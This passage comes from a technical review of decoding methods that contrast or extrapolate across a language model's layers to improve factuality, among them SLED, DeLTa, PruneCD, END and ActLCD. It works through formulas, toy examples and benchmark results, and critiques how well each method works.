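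Multiplying out the dot product explains the resemblance. If $\Delta_v = z_{L,v} - z_{\ell,v}$ is the rise in a token's logit between the two layers, then

$$(z_\ell - z_L)\cdot(q_\ell - e_i) = \Delta_i - \sum_v q_\ell(v)\,\Delta_v.$$

A candidate therefore gets a positive similarity only if the change in its logit is greater than the average change, weighted by the earlier layer's probabilities. Here the average is −0.19. Victoria's change is far above it and Surrey's is far below. Vancouver's logit fell slightly less than the average, so its similarity is just above zero. Like DoLa, SLED rewards tokens for gaining between layers, not for having a high probability at the earlier layer.

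Unlike DoLa's, the final step can't change any candidate's logit by more than $\eta$, because $p_i$ and $t_i$ both lie between 0 and 1. A token with a negligible probability, such as "NetMessage" in Li and colleagues' example, can't become the top candidate even if its probability grew enormously between layers.

But SLED has no rule that protects a confident answer, whereas DoLa has to choose any token whose probability exceeds about 0.91. SLED can change the answer from Vancouver, at 0.95, to Victoria, at 0.04, if the target puts all its probability on Victoria and the rate is above about 1.7. That would fix the error about the capital, but SLED can overturn correct answers in the same way. For the prompt "The largest city in British Columbia is", Victoria's probability rose only from 0.05 to 0.08 between the two layers, but SLED with that one earlier layer and a rate of 2 would raise it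 to 0.75. This is because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of a change, and Victoria makes up the whole target. Using all the layers makes this less likely, since layers from before Vancouver emerged would add to Vancouver's share of the target.

### Does the change point toward the truth?

The argument depends on the difference between two layers' logits resembling the direction of steepest descent in logit space, not just on the final layer usually being better. Training doesn't directly require this resemblance, since the layers can reach good final logits by any route. Belrose and colleagues made a related measurement on hidden states and found only a weak match.

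Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on text whose next tokens were known. They collected 10,000 pairs of a token and an earlier layer from FACTOR, and computed the cosine similarity between the observed change and the true gradient. They did this for six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Mixtral families. Most similarities were positive, which they took as evidence that the two directions are very close.

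A positive value only means that the angle is less than 90 degrees, and there is a simpler reason to expect one. The error $E$ is a convex function of the logits, so

$$(z_\ell - z_L)\cdot \nabla E(z_\ell) \;\ge\; E(z_\ell) - E(z_L).$$

If the final layer gives the correct token a higher probability than the earlier layer did, the right-hand side is positive, so the cosine must be positive too. The measurement therefore adds little to the loss at each layer, which already showed that the final layer is better on most tokens.

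To find the right answer, SLED also needs the correct token to have a higher similarity than the other candidates. If Vancouver were the capital, its similarity of 0.01 would count as a positive result in the measurement, but SLED would set a target with almost all of its probability on Victoria. A more useful test would measure how often the correct token has the highest similarity, especially on tokens that the final layer gets wrong.

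Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to such a test, using the estimated target directly as the output. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this gave an MC1 score of 25.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.6 for the unmodified model and 37.1 for full SLED. The target alone did worse than the final layer on these questions, although moving the final layer's output a step toward it helped.

The average also doesn't show the cases where later layers spoil a correct answer. In the earlier example, Victoria fell from 0.70 to 0.40 while Vancouver rose from 0.20 to 0.50. Vancouver's similarity is 0.98, and Victoria's is zero after clipping. With a rate of 1, SLED raises the probability of Vancouver, the wrong answer, from 0.50 to 0.69. If the final layer still ranked Victoria first, with 0.50 against 0.40 for Vancouver, SLED would change the answer to Vancouver at any rate above about 0.2.

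These are the same mistakes that DoLa makes. Combining many layers corrects for an odd result at one layer, but not for a late change that shows up in the comparison with every earlier layer. If most layers up to the twenty-fifth favour Victoria and the last few switch to Vancouver, most of the comparisons will favour Vancouver because its probability rose. SLED also decodes every layer with the model's own output matrix, so any bias in this readout that affects many layers carries into the target.

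### Averaging is a different operation

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who helped create SLED, describe it differently in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, an article on Google Research's website. They write that it takes "a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers".

SLED takes a weighted average of the *targets* inferred from the layers, not of the layers' predictions. A layer's target contains the tokens that gained probability between that layer and the final one, while its prediction contains the tokens that already had a high probability at that layer. Averaging the predictions would move the output back toward the earlier layers, whereas SLED moves it further away from them.

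The table shows Victoria's probability in the two British Columbia cases. The average weights both layers equally, and SLED uses a rate of 1.

| What the later layers did | Middle layer | Final layer | Average | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved toward Victoria | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.28 (answer: Vancouver) | 0.65 (answer: Victoria) |
| Moved away from Victoria | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 (answer: Victoria) | 0.23 (answer: Vancouver) |

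Averaging and extrapolation each succeed on the case where the other fails. In the first row, both layers rank Vancouver above Victoria, so no weighted average of them can put Victoria first. Extrapolation can put a token first even when no layer ranked it first.

Rashtchian and Juan's example shows why the distinction matters. Six toys cost 10 tokens each, with a 10% discount for buying four or more. A model writes "6 x 10" and then "=", when it should write another "x" to apply the discount. They explain that many intermediate layers predict "x", and that SLED uses this information to get the right answer, 54.

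If SLED did nothing more than this, its formula would lower the probability of "x". Suppose that "x" and "=" are the only possible tokens, and that the probability of "x" falls from 0.8 at a middle layer to 0.4 at the final one. Averaging the two layers equally gives "x" 0.6, which corrects the mistake. In SLED, "x" has a negative similarity, so the target is entirely "=", and a rate of 1 lowers "x" to 0.23.

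The paper has a similar example that fits the formula better. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has to work out the pay of someone who earns $10 an hour, and 1.2 times as much for five hours of overtime. Without SLED the model writes "5 x $10 = $50", and with SLED it writes "5 x $10 x 1.2 = $60". The top token of the estimated target is "x" for layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26, and "=" for layer 31. These targets show that "x" gained strongly after those layers, not that layer 1 had predicted it. It would be surprising if layer 1 had, because Gupta and colleagues found that early layers mostly predict very frequent tokens. The online article may have described targets like these as predictions.

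### SLED's gains over greedy decoding

Zhang and colleagues compared SLED with greedy decoding, which always chooses the final layer's top token. The table gives LLaMA 2 models' scores with greedy decoding, then with SLED. The third column of scores is the share of TruthfulQA's open-ended questions that a model answered both truthfully and informatively.

| Model | FACTOR Wiki | TruthfulQA MC1 | True and informative | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
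|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 58.2 → 67.3 | 33.2 → 34.2 | 24.0 → 52.9 | 61.0 → 61.3 | 14.0 → 15.0 |
| 7B chat | 56.8 → 64.7 | 35.6 → 37.1 | 38.7 → 55.7 | 63.7 → 64.7 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| 13B base | 63.7 → 70.9 | 33.7 → 34.2 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 66.1 → 66.8 | 28.7 → 29.3 |
| 13B chat | 62.1 → 67.5 | 36.5 → 37.1 | 47.1 → 58.9 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| 70B base | 72.8 → 77.5 | 33.7 → 35.1 | 18.5 → 43.7 | 75.2 → 75.2 | 56.3 → 57.1 |
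| 70B chat | 69.1 → 74.0 | 36.0 → 38.3 | 31.3 → 47.7 | 77.3 → 77.4 | 54.6 → 54.8 |

SLED helped a lot on FACTOR and open-ended TruthfulQA, but very little on reasoning. For the 7B and 13B chat models, the gain on GSM8K was one extra correct answer out of 1,319.

The gains on open-ended answers are the best evidence for the method. Part of these gains comes from fewer refusals, since the 70B base model declined 13% of questions with SLED and 37% without it. But refusals count as truthful, and the 70B model's share of truthful answers still rose from 55% to 59%. In the 7B base model, the share rose from 33% to 56%.

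The FACTOR gains probably have much less to do with the layers. As in DoLa's multiple-choice tests, the completion with the fewest tokens excluded by the cut-off usually scores highest, whatever the earlier layers predicted. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates and scales on a subset of FACTOR. At a rate of 0.01, no candidate's logit can move by more than 0.01, so the results at that rate show how much the cut-off does by itself.

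| Model | Greedy | Best score at a rate of 0.01 | Best score at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 52.0 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| 7B chat | 64.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 13B base | 57.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

With almost no correction from the earlier layers, the 7B base model still achieved 14.5 points of its 16-point gain, and the 7B chat model achieved its full gain. At the other extreme, a rate of 10 lowered scores to between 41.5 and 56.5, worse than greedy decoding in most settings.

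The cut-off cannot explain the open-ended results, because greedy decoding chooses the top token, which is always among the $k$ candidates. The change in those results must come from the gradient step or some other difference in the settings.

The gains were moderate on short factual questions, where the models wrote their own answers. Exact-match accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat rose from 44.4% to 47.6% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The 13B chat model gained 0.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.5 points on Natural Questions.

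Another ablation skipped the estimated target. It scaled the raw differences between layers to lie between −1 and 1, averaged them and used the result as the gradient. This gave the 7B chat model an MC2 score of 39.8, compared with 63.9 for SLED. But the 13B chat model's MC1 score was slightly higher without the target, at 37.3 instead of 37.1. The choice of layers mattered less. On a tenth of GSM8K, using all the layers worked better than using only the lower or upper half, and even a single earlier layer gave good results.

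SLED is slower than greedy decoding. With a scale of 20, the time per token rose by about 32% in the 7B model and 70% in the 70B model, mostly because SLED decodes every layer.

The method also improves FACTOR scores in other model families. The gains range from 2.1 points for LLaMA-3-70B to 7.7 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with the two original Gemma models and both Mixtral models in between. In an August 2025 revision of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report improvements in Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and GPT-OSS models with 1 to 45 billion parameters. Rashtchian and Juan also report higher accuracy for Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral, by up to 16% on two difficult datasets. The method is therefore not limited to LLaMA. Comparing it with the cut-off alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the earlier layers.

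### Fitting a line through the last layers

He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, made that kind of comparison for a simpler method. DeLTa treats each token's logits at successive layers as points on a graph and fits a straight line through them. For a token $v$ and the layers from $s$ to $L$, it finds the intercept $a_v$ and slope $b_v$ with the smallest squared error, and then reads the line at a chosen depth $x$:

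$$\hat z_v(x) = a_v + b_v\,x.$$

If $x > L$, the line gives the logits of a virtual layer after the model's last layer. DeLTa then applies DoLa's plausibility constraint and a softmax.

He and colleagues present this as continuing the trend, and illustrate it with a 32-layer model extended to a virtual 33rd layer, using the choice between Seattle and Olympia. But in the experiments, they used validation questions to choose between taking the line's value at the last real layer and taking it half a layer further on. The last real layer was chosen for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

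Reading the line there smooths the logits and doesn't extrapolate at all. With three layers, the fitted value is

$$\hat z_v(L) = \tfrac{5}{6}\,z_{L,v} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z_{L-1,v} - \tfrac{1}{6}\,z_{L-2,v}.$$

The line partly reverses sudden changes in the last layer and leaves steady changes as they were. A token whose logits are 1, 2 and 5 ends up with 4.67 instead of 5, because its last jump was larger than the trend. One with logits of 3, 4 and 2 ends up with 2.5 instead of 2, so the method can restore some support for an answer that lost it late. In most of its tests, the method therefore partly undid the final layer's changes, although it was designed to go beyond that layer.

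The table compares the raw model, the plausibility constraint alone, and DeLTa, in that order. "True and informative" again refers to open-ended TruthfulQA.

| Model | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 |
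| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 |

The constraint matters more here than in greedy decoding, because these models sampled their tokens at random. It explains all of DeLTa's gain on TriviaQA and much of the gain on GSM8K. In several cases the two scores had to be identical, because a line through only the last two layers gives exactly the original logit at the last layer, so DeLTa changes nothing.

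The line itself helped on StrategyQA, adding 2.8 to 6.1 points to the score from the constraint alone. The raw model is a less reliable baseline because He and colleagues ran it without the repetition penalty they applied to the other methods.

Only two combinations extrapolated, both on TruthfulQA. Compared with the raw model, Qwen's score rose by 1.3 points and Mistral's fell by 6.8, although Mistral still scored higher than with the constraint alone. For Mistral, the line passed through layers 31 and 32, so the new logits were $1.5\,z_{32} - 0.5\,z_{31}$, a mild form of layer contrast.

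He and colleagues also checked how well straight lines fit. The fit was poor when they started from the lower layers, but over the last four or five layers $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, rose to around 0.8. Some of that improvement comes automatically from fitting fewer points, since a line fits any two points perfectly. The dip in the middle of some models is a reason not to extend a trend over many layers. DeLTa is also slower than the raw model, taking 1.4 times as long per token in Qwen and about five times as long in Llama.

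### Extrapolating only some tokens

*Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already extrapolated further past the last layer, but only for tokens with a steady trend across layers. The method fits lines to probabilities instead of logits and then applies a layer contrast like DoLa's.

The method first checks whether the prediction's rate of change shifted sharply at the end. With $J_\ell$ for the JSD between layer $\ell$ and the layer before it, extrapolation begins only if

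$$\frac{|J_L - J_{L-1}|}{J_{L-1}} > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold set with validation questions. The method then takes the most likely tokens and keeps those whose probability rose at every step, or fell at every step, over roughly the last ten layers. It fits a line to each and usually reads it about five layers past the end.

Extending probabilities in this way can make them negative. If the middle layer in the British Columbia example is five layers before the end, continuing each straight line for another five layers takes Vancouver from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.40 and Victoria from 0.15 to 0.40 to 0.65, which corrects the answer. But it also takes Surrey from 0.25 to 0.10 to −0.05. Das and colleagues therefore add a step that restores a token's original probability if extrapolation would drop it from the group of most likely tokens.

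Each plausible token then gets DoLa's score, with the extrapolated distribution $\hat p$ in place of the final layer's: $\log \frac{\hat p(w)}{q_M(w)}$. Das and colleagues choose the reference layer by its entropy, which measures how spread out its prediction is, instead of by its distance from the final layer.

On the original LLaMA models, the full method raised StrategyQA accuracy from 60.1% to 64.8% at 7B and from 69.9% to 74.3% at 33B. GSM8K accuracy rose from 10.8% to 11.0% at 7B and from 33.8% to 38.4% at 33B. On TruthfulQA, the MC1 score rose from 25.6 to 36.1 at 7B but fell from 31.7 to 29.9 at 33B.

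Das and colleagues separated the effects of contrast and extrapolation on TruthfulQA with the 7B model.

| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.6 | 40.6 |
| Extrapolation only | 26.8 | 48.4 |
| Contrast only | 32.7 | 62.4 |
| Contrast, with selected tokens extrapolated | 36.1 | 63.7 |
| Contrast, with all tokens extrapolated | 30.5 | 54.4 |

Most of the gain came from the contrast. Extrapolating selected tokens added 3.4 points to MC1, but extrapolating all of them gave a lower score than extrapolating none. A consistent trend over several layers seems worth extending, but the general tendency of later layers to improve predictions is not enough to justify extrapolating every token.

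The method rarely extrapolates outside TruthfulQA. In the 7B model, it extrapolated for 9.9% of tokens on TruthfulQA but only 1.7% on FACTOR and 1.6% on StrategyQA, so the contrast and the choice of reference layer probably account for most of the improvement on those last two tests. Extending the lines much further than five layers made accuracy drop quickly, which Das and colleagues attribute to unwanted tokens rising to the top of the ranking.

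## Choosing which layer to compare with, and when

The result of a layer contrast depends on which prediction it subtracts. DoLa subtracts the prediction of the layer that differs most from the final one, while SLED avoids choosing one layer by pooling all the earlier ones. Other researchers have looked for a better reference layer, replaced it with a damaged copy of the model, or trained a second network to decide which tokens need a contrast.

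### The most different layer can be the least informative

On TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues got the best results in all four LLaMA models by limiting DoLa's choice to the highest range of layers. This suggests that DoLa's rule doesn't reliably find the best layer, since having more layers to choose from should otherwise do no harm. If the rule could choose any layer, it would usually pick layer 0 for ordinary tokens, at least in LLaMA-7B.

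Even within a range, the rule barely varies which layer it selects. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recorded the rule's selections for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The rule consistently selected layer 16 when the range was layers 16 to 31, and it selected layer 0 when the range was layers 0 to 15.

They also found that the predictions DoLa subtracts contain almost no information. The table gives averages over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts for the same model. The third column shows how many equally likely tokens would have the same entropy, and the last shows how many of a prediction's top 25 tokens are also in the full model's top 25.

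| Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Equally likely tokens | Shared top-25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 4 | 25 |
| DoLa's early exit | 11.75 | 126,700 | 0.43 |
| Model with some layers skipped | 2.27 | 10 | 15.50 |

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a uniform distribution over them has an entropy of $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$ nats. The entropy of the early exit's distribution is only about 0.01 nats lower.

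Subtracting a uniform distribution changes no ranking. If the reference layer gives each of $V$ tokens a probability of $1/V$, the score of a plausible token is

$$\ln p(w) - \ln \tfrac{1}{V} = \ln p(w) + \ln V.$$

Every plausible token gains the same amount, so softmax returns the final layer's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

DoLa's rule nevertheless tends to select layers with flat distributions. In the British Columbia example, the JSD between the middle and final layers was 0.048 nats. The JSD between the final layer and a uniform distribution over 128,256 tokens is 0.693 nats, almost the maximum, because the final layer puts all its probability on three tokens and the uniform distribution gives those three almost none. Given both as candidates, DoLa would subtract the uniform distribution and answer Vancouver, whereas subtracting the middle layer would have given Victoria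 a probability of 0.68.

Comparing with a layer whose distribution is nearly flat can still change the top token when two candidates are close. An entropy 0.01 nats below the maximum corresponds to logits with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Vancouver's lead over Victoria, 0.50 to 0.40, disappears if its logit at the reference layer is 0.23 higher than Victoria's, so ordinary variation in such a layer could reverse their order.

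Some of the flatness may come from the readout. Yu and colleagues ran DoLa's generation tests with Hugging Face's implementation, which leaves out the final normalisation. If they measured entropy with the same code, a logit lens that includes the normalisation, or a tuned lens, might reveal more information at layer 16.

### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the last layers sharpen the prediction by amplifying tokens that earlier layers had begun to favour, and that an early exit misses this step. So they ran the model up to a middle layer, skipped the next eight layers, and ran the rest. This produced the third prediction in the table, which is less certain than the full model's but has most of the same top candidates.

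The full method, PruneCD, chooses which layers to skip by removing each one in turn and measuring how far the model's MC1 score falls on TruthfulQA validation questions. It skips the layers whose removal lowers the score most. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it skips between three and eight layers (in one example, layers 6, 7, 9 and 12). To save time, it first narrows the search to the half of the layers that matter least for perplexity on general text. The weakened model should still write fluently but make more factual mistakes, such as writing 1916 instead of 1911.

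The selected layers stay the same for every token. With $p$ for the full model's distribution and $r$ for the weakened model's, the score is

$$\log p(w) - \lambda \log r(w),$$

followed by the usual plausibility constraint. The strength $\lambda$ is between 1.0 and 1.5 on TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question-answering tests, where the full model's own ranking therefore counts for much more than it does in DoLa.

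The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent, are:

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The largest gain, from PruneCD, is also the least trustworthy, because the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why it was unsure. With that explanation, a refusal counts as informative as well as truthful.

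The GSM8K gain is more convincing. It was 4.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.2 in the 1-billion one. Most of it remained when Yu and colleagues used the same value of $\lambda$ for every test and chose the layers using only TruthfulQA. The 8-billion model gained less than a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

PruneCD is also faster than DoLa because it runs the full and weakened models in one batch. It generated 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 30.8 for DoLa and 35.8 for greedy decoding, but it used some extra memory.

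The weakened model's prediction passes through the real last layer, so PruneCD needs no readout and has no translation error to correct. But it no longer compares a middle layer with the final one. It is closer to Li and colleagues' original method, except that it replaces the small model with a weakened copy of the large one. PruneCD uses labelled questions to choose where to weaken the copy.

### Choosing a layer by its entropy

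A simpler way to avoid flat layers is to measure entropy directly. Das and colleagues compute it at each candidate layer $\ell$, using that layer's distribution $q_\ell$:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_w q_\ell(w) \ln q_\ell(w).$$

They then subtract the layer with the lowest entropy for open-ended prompts and the one with the highest for factual prompts. Their example of an open-ended prompt is whether mastering a sport makes you smarter in school, and their factual example is which US government department Alan Greenspan headed from 1987 to 2006. In the experiments, they treated all of TruthfulQA as open-ended and every other benchmark as factual, rather than classifying each prompt.

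They based the distinction on 100 prompts sampled from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In the upper layers of LLaMA-7B, the predictions on TruthfulQA kept changing, although their entropy fluctuated less than on the other two datasets. They took this as a sign that the upper layers are overconfident on such questions, in which case a confident upper layer would be a good one to subtract.

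The table compares reference layers for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. All five versions also extrapolate selected tokens past the last layer.

| Reference layer | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 36.1 | 63.7 |
| Largest JSD (DoLa's rule) | 34.3 | 62.8 |
| Embedding layer | 31.3 | 61.2 |
| Highest entropy | 30.2 | 58.1 |
| Random | 29.3 | 56.7 |

The lowest-entropy layer did best and the highest-entropy layer did little better than a random one, which is consistent with the idea that layers with flat predictions make poor references. But without extrapolation, choosing the lowest-entropy layer did only about as well as DoLa, so its advantage depended on combining the two. Choosing the highest-entropy layer on the other benchmarks is harder to justify, because it selects the layer with the flattest prediction.

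### A separate measure for each candidate token

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, object to using one reference layer for all the candidate tokens at a given step. Victoria's probability might rise at layer 20 and Surrey's at layer 28, so no single layer comes just before both changes. Their method, END, looks at each token's probability over a whole set of middle and upper layers $S$. It calculates what share of the total comes from each layer, and then the entropy of those shares:

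$$s_\ell(v) = \frac{q_\ell(v)}{\sum_{k \in S} q_k(v)}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_{\ell \in S} s_\ell(v) \ln s_\ell(v).$$

A token that is equally likely at every layer has a high $E$. A token that appears suddenly has most of its total in a few layers, so its $E$ is low. END multiplies the final probability by a factor that favours low values:

$$p(v)\, e^{-\lambda E(v)}.$$

If $S$ contains only the two layers of the British Columbia example, $E$ is 0.69 for Vancouver, 0.59 for Victoria and 0.60 for Surrey. With $\lambda = 3$, the highest value Wu and colleagues tried for free-form answers, the new probabilities are 0.43 for Vancouver, 0.46 for Victoria and 0.11 for Surrey, so the most likely answer is Victoria, which is correct.

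Surrey also gains, although its probability fell from 0.25 to 0.10 between the layers. Entropy depends on how uneven the shares are, not on their order, so END treats a steep fall the same as a steep rise. This is a flaw if the aim is to reward facts that later layers add.

A steep rise in a token's probability is also a poor sign that the token is correct. In the example that motivated END, LLaMA-2-7B was about to name Sun Yat-sen. Its probability for "Sun" rose sharply in the upper layers, but so did its probabilities for "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". The rise separated names from other words but did not identify the right name.

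END seems to help mainly by getting the model to give a specific answer. On open-ended TruthfulQA, it raised the share of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers that were both true and informative from 39.4% to 61.2%, compared with 49.0% for DoLa. Refusals fell from 20.3% to 5.5%. When the model only had to rank given answers, its MC1 score rose by just 0.9 points.

Those answers were also more often correct. If all refusals count as truthful, the share of true statements among the remaining answers rose from about 48% to 65%. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the share rose from about 60% to 68%. Its overall truthfulness still fell, because the model refused far less. On short factual questions, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gained 2.5 points on TriviaQA and 2.2 on Natural Questions.

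### Using attention to pick the layer

The rules so far depend on predictions decoded from middle layers, so they can pick the wrong layer when that decoding is poor. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, choose the layer using attention weights, which need no decoding. At each layer, they average across heads the weights given to the earlier tokens. They try three rules, which pick the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's (by JSD), is most spread out, or is most concentrated. They then subtract as in DoLa, which still uses logits decoded from the chosen layer.

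The table gives TruthfulQA MC2 scores for six of their ten models.

| Model | No contrast | DoLa | Most different attention | Most spread out | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Phi-2 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
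| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The concentrated-attention rule chose clearly better layers in LLaMA-7B and Phi-2. In LLaMA-7B, it chose various layers between 22 and 30, while DoLa and the most-different rule both chose layer 16 for over 80% of tokens.

In Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, the choice of layer made almost no difference. Even opposite rules for choosing it gave the same score, though every version beat the unmodified model by more than eight points. If the choice doesn't matter, the gain probably comes from something else in the method.

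The scoring of multiple-choice answers is a likely cause. Sakai and colleagues follow DoLa's procedure, in which the penalty for excluded tokens can decide the answer by itself. Without the final softmax, a flat reference layer also adds about 10.4 to the score of each plausible token when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so longer answers score higher.

On FACTOR's Wiki questions, the four contrast methods scored within 0.6 points of one another with LLaMA-7B. All four lowered LLaMA-65B's score on the same questions and reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the News questions from 67.7% to between 44.0% and 52.7%, so choosing the layer differently did not prevent the losses.

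Sakai and colleagues also tried using one attention head at a time to choose layers. In LLaMA-7B, head 6 alone gave an MC2 score of 64.9, compared with 62.7 for the average of all heads. It also ranked first on a related score in three of five random samples of 100 TruthfulQA questions. This suggests that the heads really do differ, but all five samples came from the same benchmark, and none of the experiments involved free-form answers.

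### Learning when to contrast

Contrasting layers at every token can introduce errors where the model was already right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SLED, give an example from GSM8K in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*. A dog shelter has 4 toys for 4 dogs, then takes in more dogs. With DoLa, the model started by counting 4 more toys as needed for the original dogs, and based the rest of its calculation on that mistake.

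ActLCD uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that switches the contrast on or off for each token. The network learns to make choices that earn a high total reward over the whole text.

- The *state* is what the network sees before each token: hidden states and logits from several layers, given the text so far.
- The *action* is either to apply DoLa's contrast or to use the final layer's prediction unchanged.
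- The *reward* is 1 for a contrast where the labels call for one and 2 for correctly leaving a token alone. An unnecessary contrast costs 1, and a missed one costs 5.

These numbers determine how cautious the network should be. Let $h$ be the probability that a token needs a contrast. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, applying it has the higher expected reward when

$$h - (1-h) > 2(1-h) - 5h, \quad \text{or} \quad h > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

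The network should therefore intervene even when the token is probably fine. With these rewards, it caught 90.6% of the tokens that needed a contrast, up from 61.0% with default rewards. About 71% of its interventions were correct.

Training uses a fixed set of labelled text. One network first learns to imitate the labels. A second then learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the system considers only actions to which the first network assigns a high enough probability. This restriction (batch-constrained Q-learning) prevents the second network from relying on actions that are rare in its training data.

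The table compares greedy decoding, DoLa and ActLCD, in that order. All scores are percentages.

| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 40.8 / 44.7 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 75.3 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 / 48.4 / 57.4 | 69.6 / 67.4 / 72.6 | 60.1 / 57.0 / 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.9 / 51.8 / 57.7 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 73.8 | 53.2 / 51.1 / 59.0 |
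| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 / 41.8 / 43.4 | 74.8 / 73.5 / 77.3 | 82.1 / 81.2 / 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 44.7 / 50.5 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 76.5 | 70.4 / 66.2 / 70.8 |

ActLCD uses the same subtraction as DoLa, but it raised GSM8K accuracy in all five models, while DoLa lowered it in four. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens the subtraction is applied to. With ActLCD, models also recommended non-existent software packages less often in 17 of 18 combinations of model and programming language. The gains were smaller on long factual answers, and GLM-4's combined score for precision and coverage fell by 1.5 points. ActLCD's extra network made generation only 3% to 5% slower than with DoLa.

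Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training, applying the contrast only when the model's confidence was above a threshold. On StrategyQA, this did worse than greedy decoding in four of the five models at every threshold they tried. They conclude that confidence alone is not enough to decide when to apply the contrast. But they tested contrasting only confident predictions, which the plausibility constraint often leaves unchanged. Contrasting only uncertain ones might work better.

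GPT-4o was given each of the model's outputs with the correct answer, and it labelled the hallucinated parts. ActLCD uses only the model's own hidden states and logits while generating text, but it learned when to intervene from outside answers and a stronger model, so it doesn't count as a correction from the model's own signal alone. Other methods also use some labelled questions, but only to choose a few numbers, such as a range of layers or a value of $\lambda$, whereas ActLCD trains on a label for every token. The annotation prompts also include questions from TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, so some of the gain on those two tests may come from familiarity with that kind of question.

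ActLCD's labels mark the model's errors, whether or not a contrast would have corrected them. Cases where later layers replaced a right answer with a wrong one are therefore labeled for a contrast, which lowers the right answer's probability even further. Even a network that detected every error perfectly would make these errors worse, because ActLCD has no action that moves the output back toward the middle layer.

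## Going back to an answer that later layers overruled

When later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one, neither DoLa nor ActLCD can restore the earlier answer. Several other methods therefore add a middle layer's prediction to the final one instead of subtracting it. The simplest method averages the two distributions. In the British Columbia case, where subtraction made the error worse, averaging puts Victoria first again.

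| Token | Middle layer | Final layer | After contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Victoria | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Surrey | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The weights don't have to be equal. If the middle layer has a weight of $w$ and the final layer $1-w$, Victoria gets $0.40 + 0.30w$ and Vancouver $0.50 - 0.30w$, so Victoria scores higher for any $w$ above one sixth. But averaging can also undo a correction that the later layers made, so a method needs some way to determine when to rely on the middle layer.

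### Choosing the layer with hindsight

*RAEE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines the text classification errors of RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer model that fills in missing words. On average, at least one middle layer had the right answer for 90.66% of the questions that the final layer got wrong, which makes this approach look very promising.

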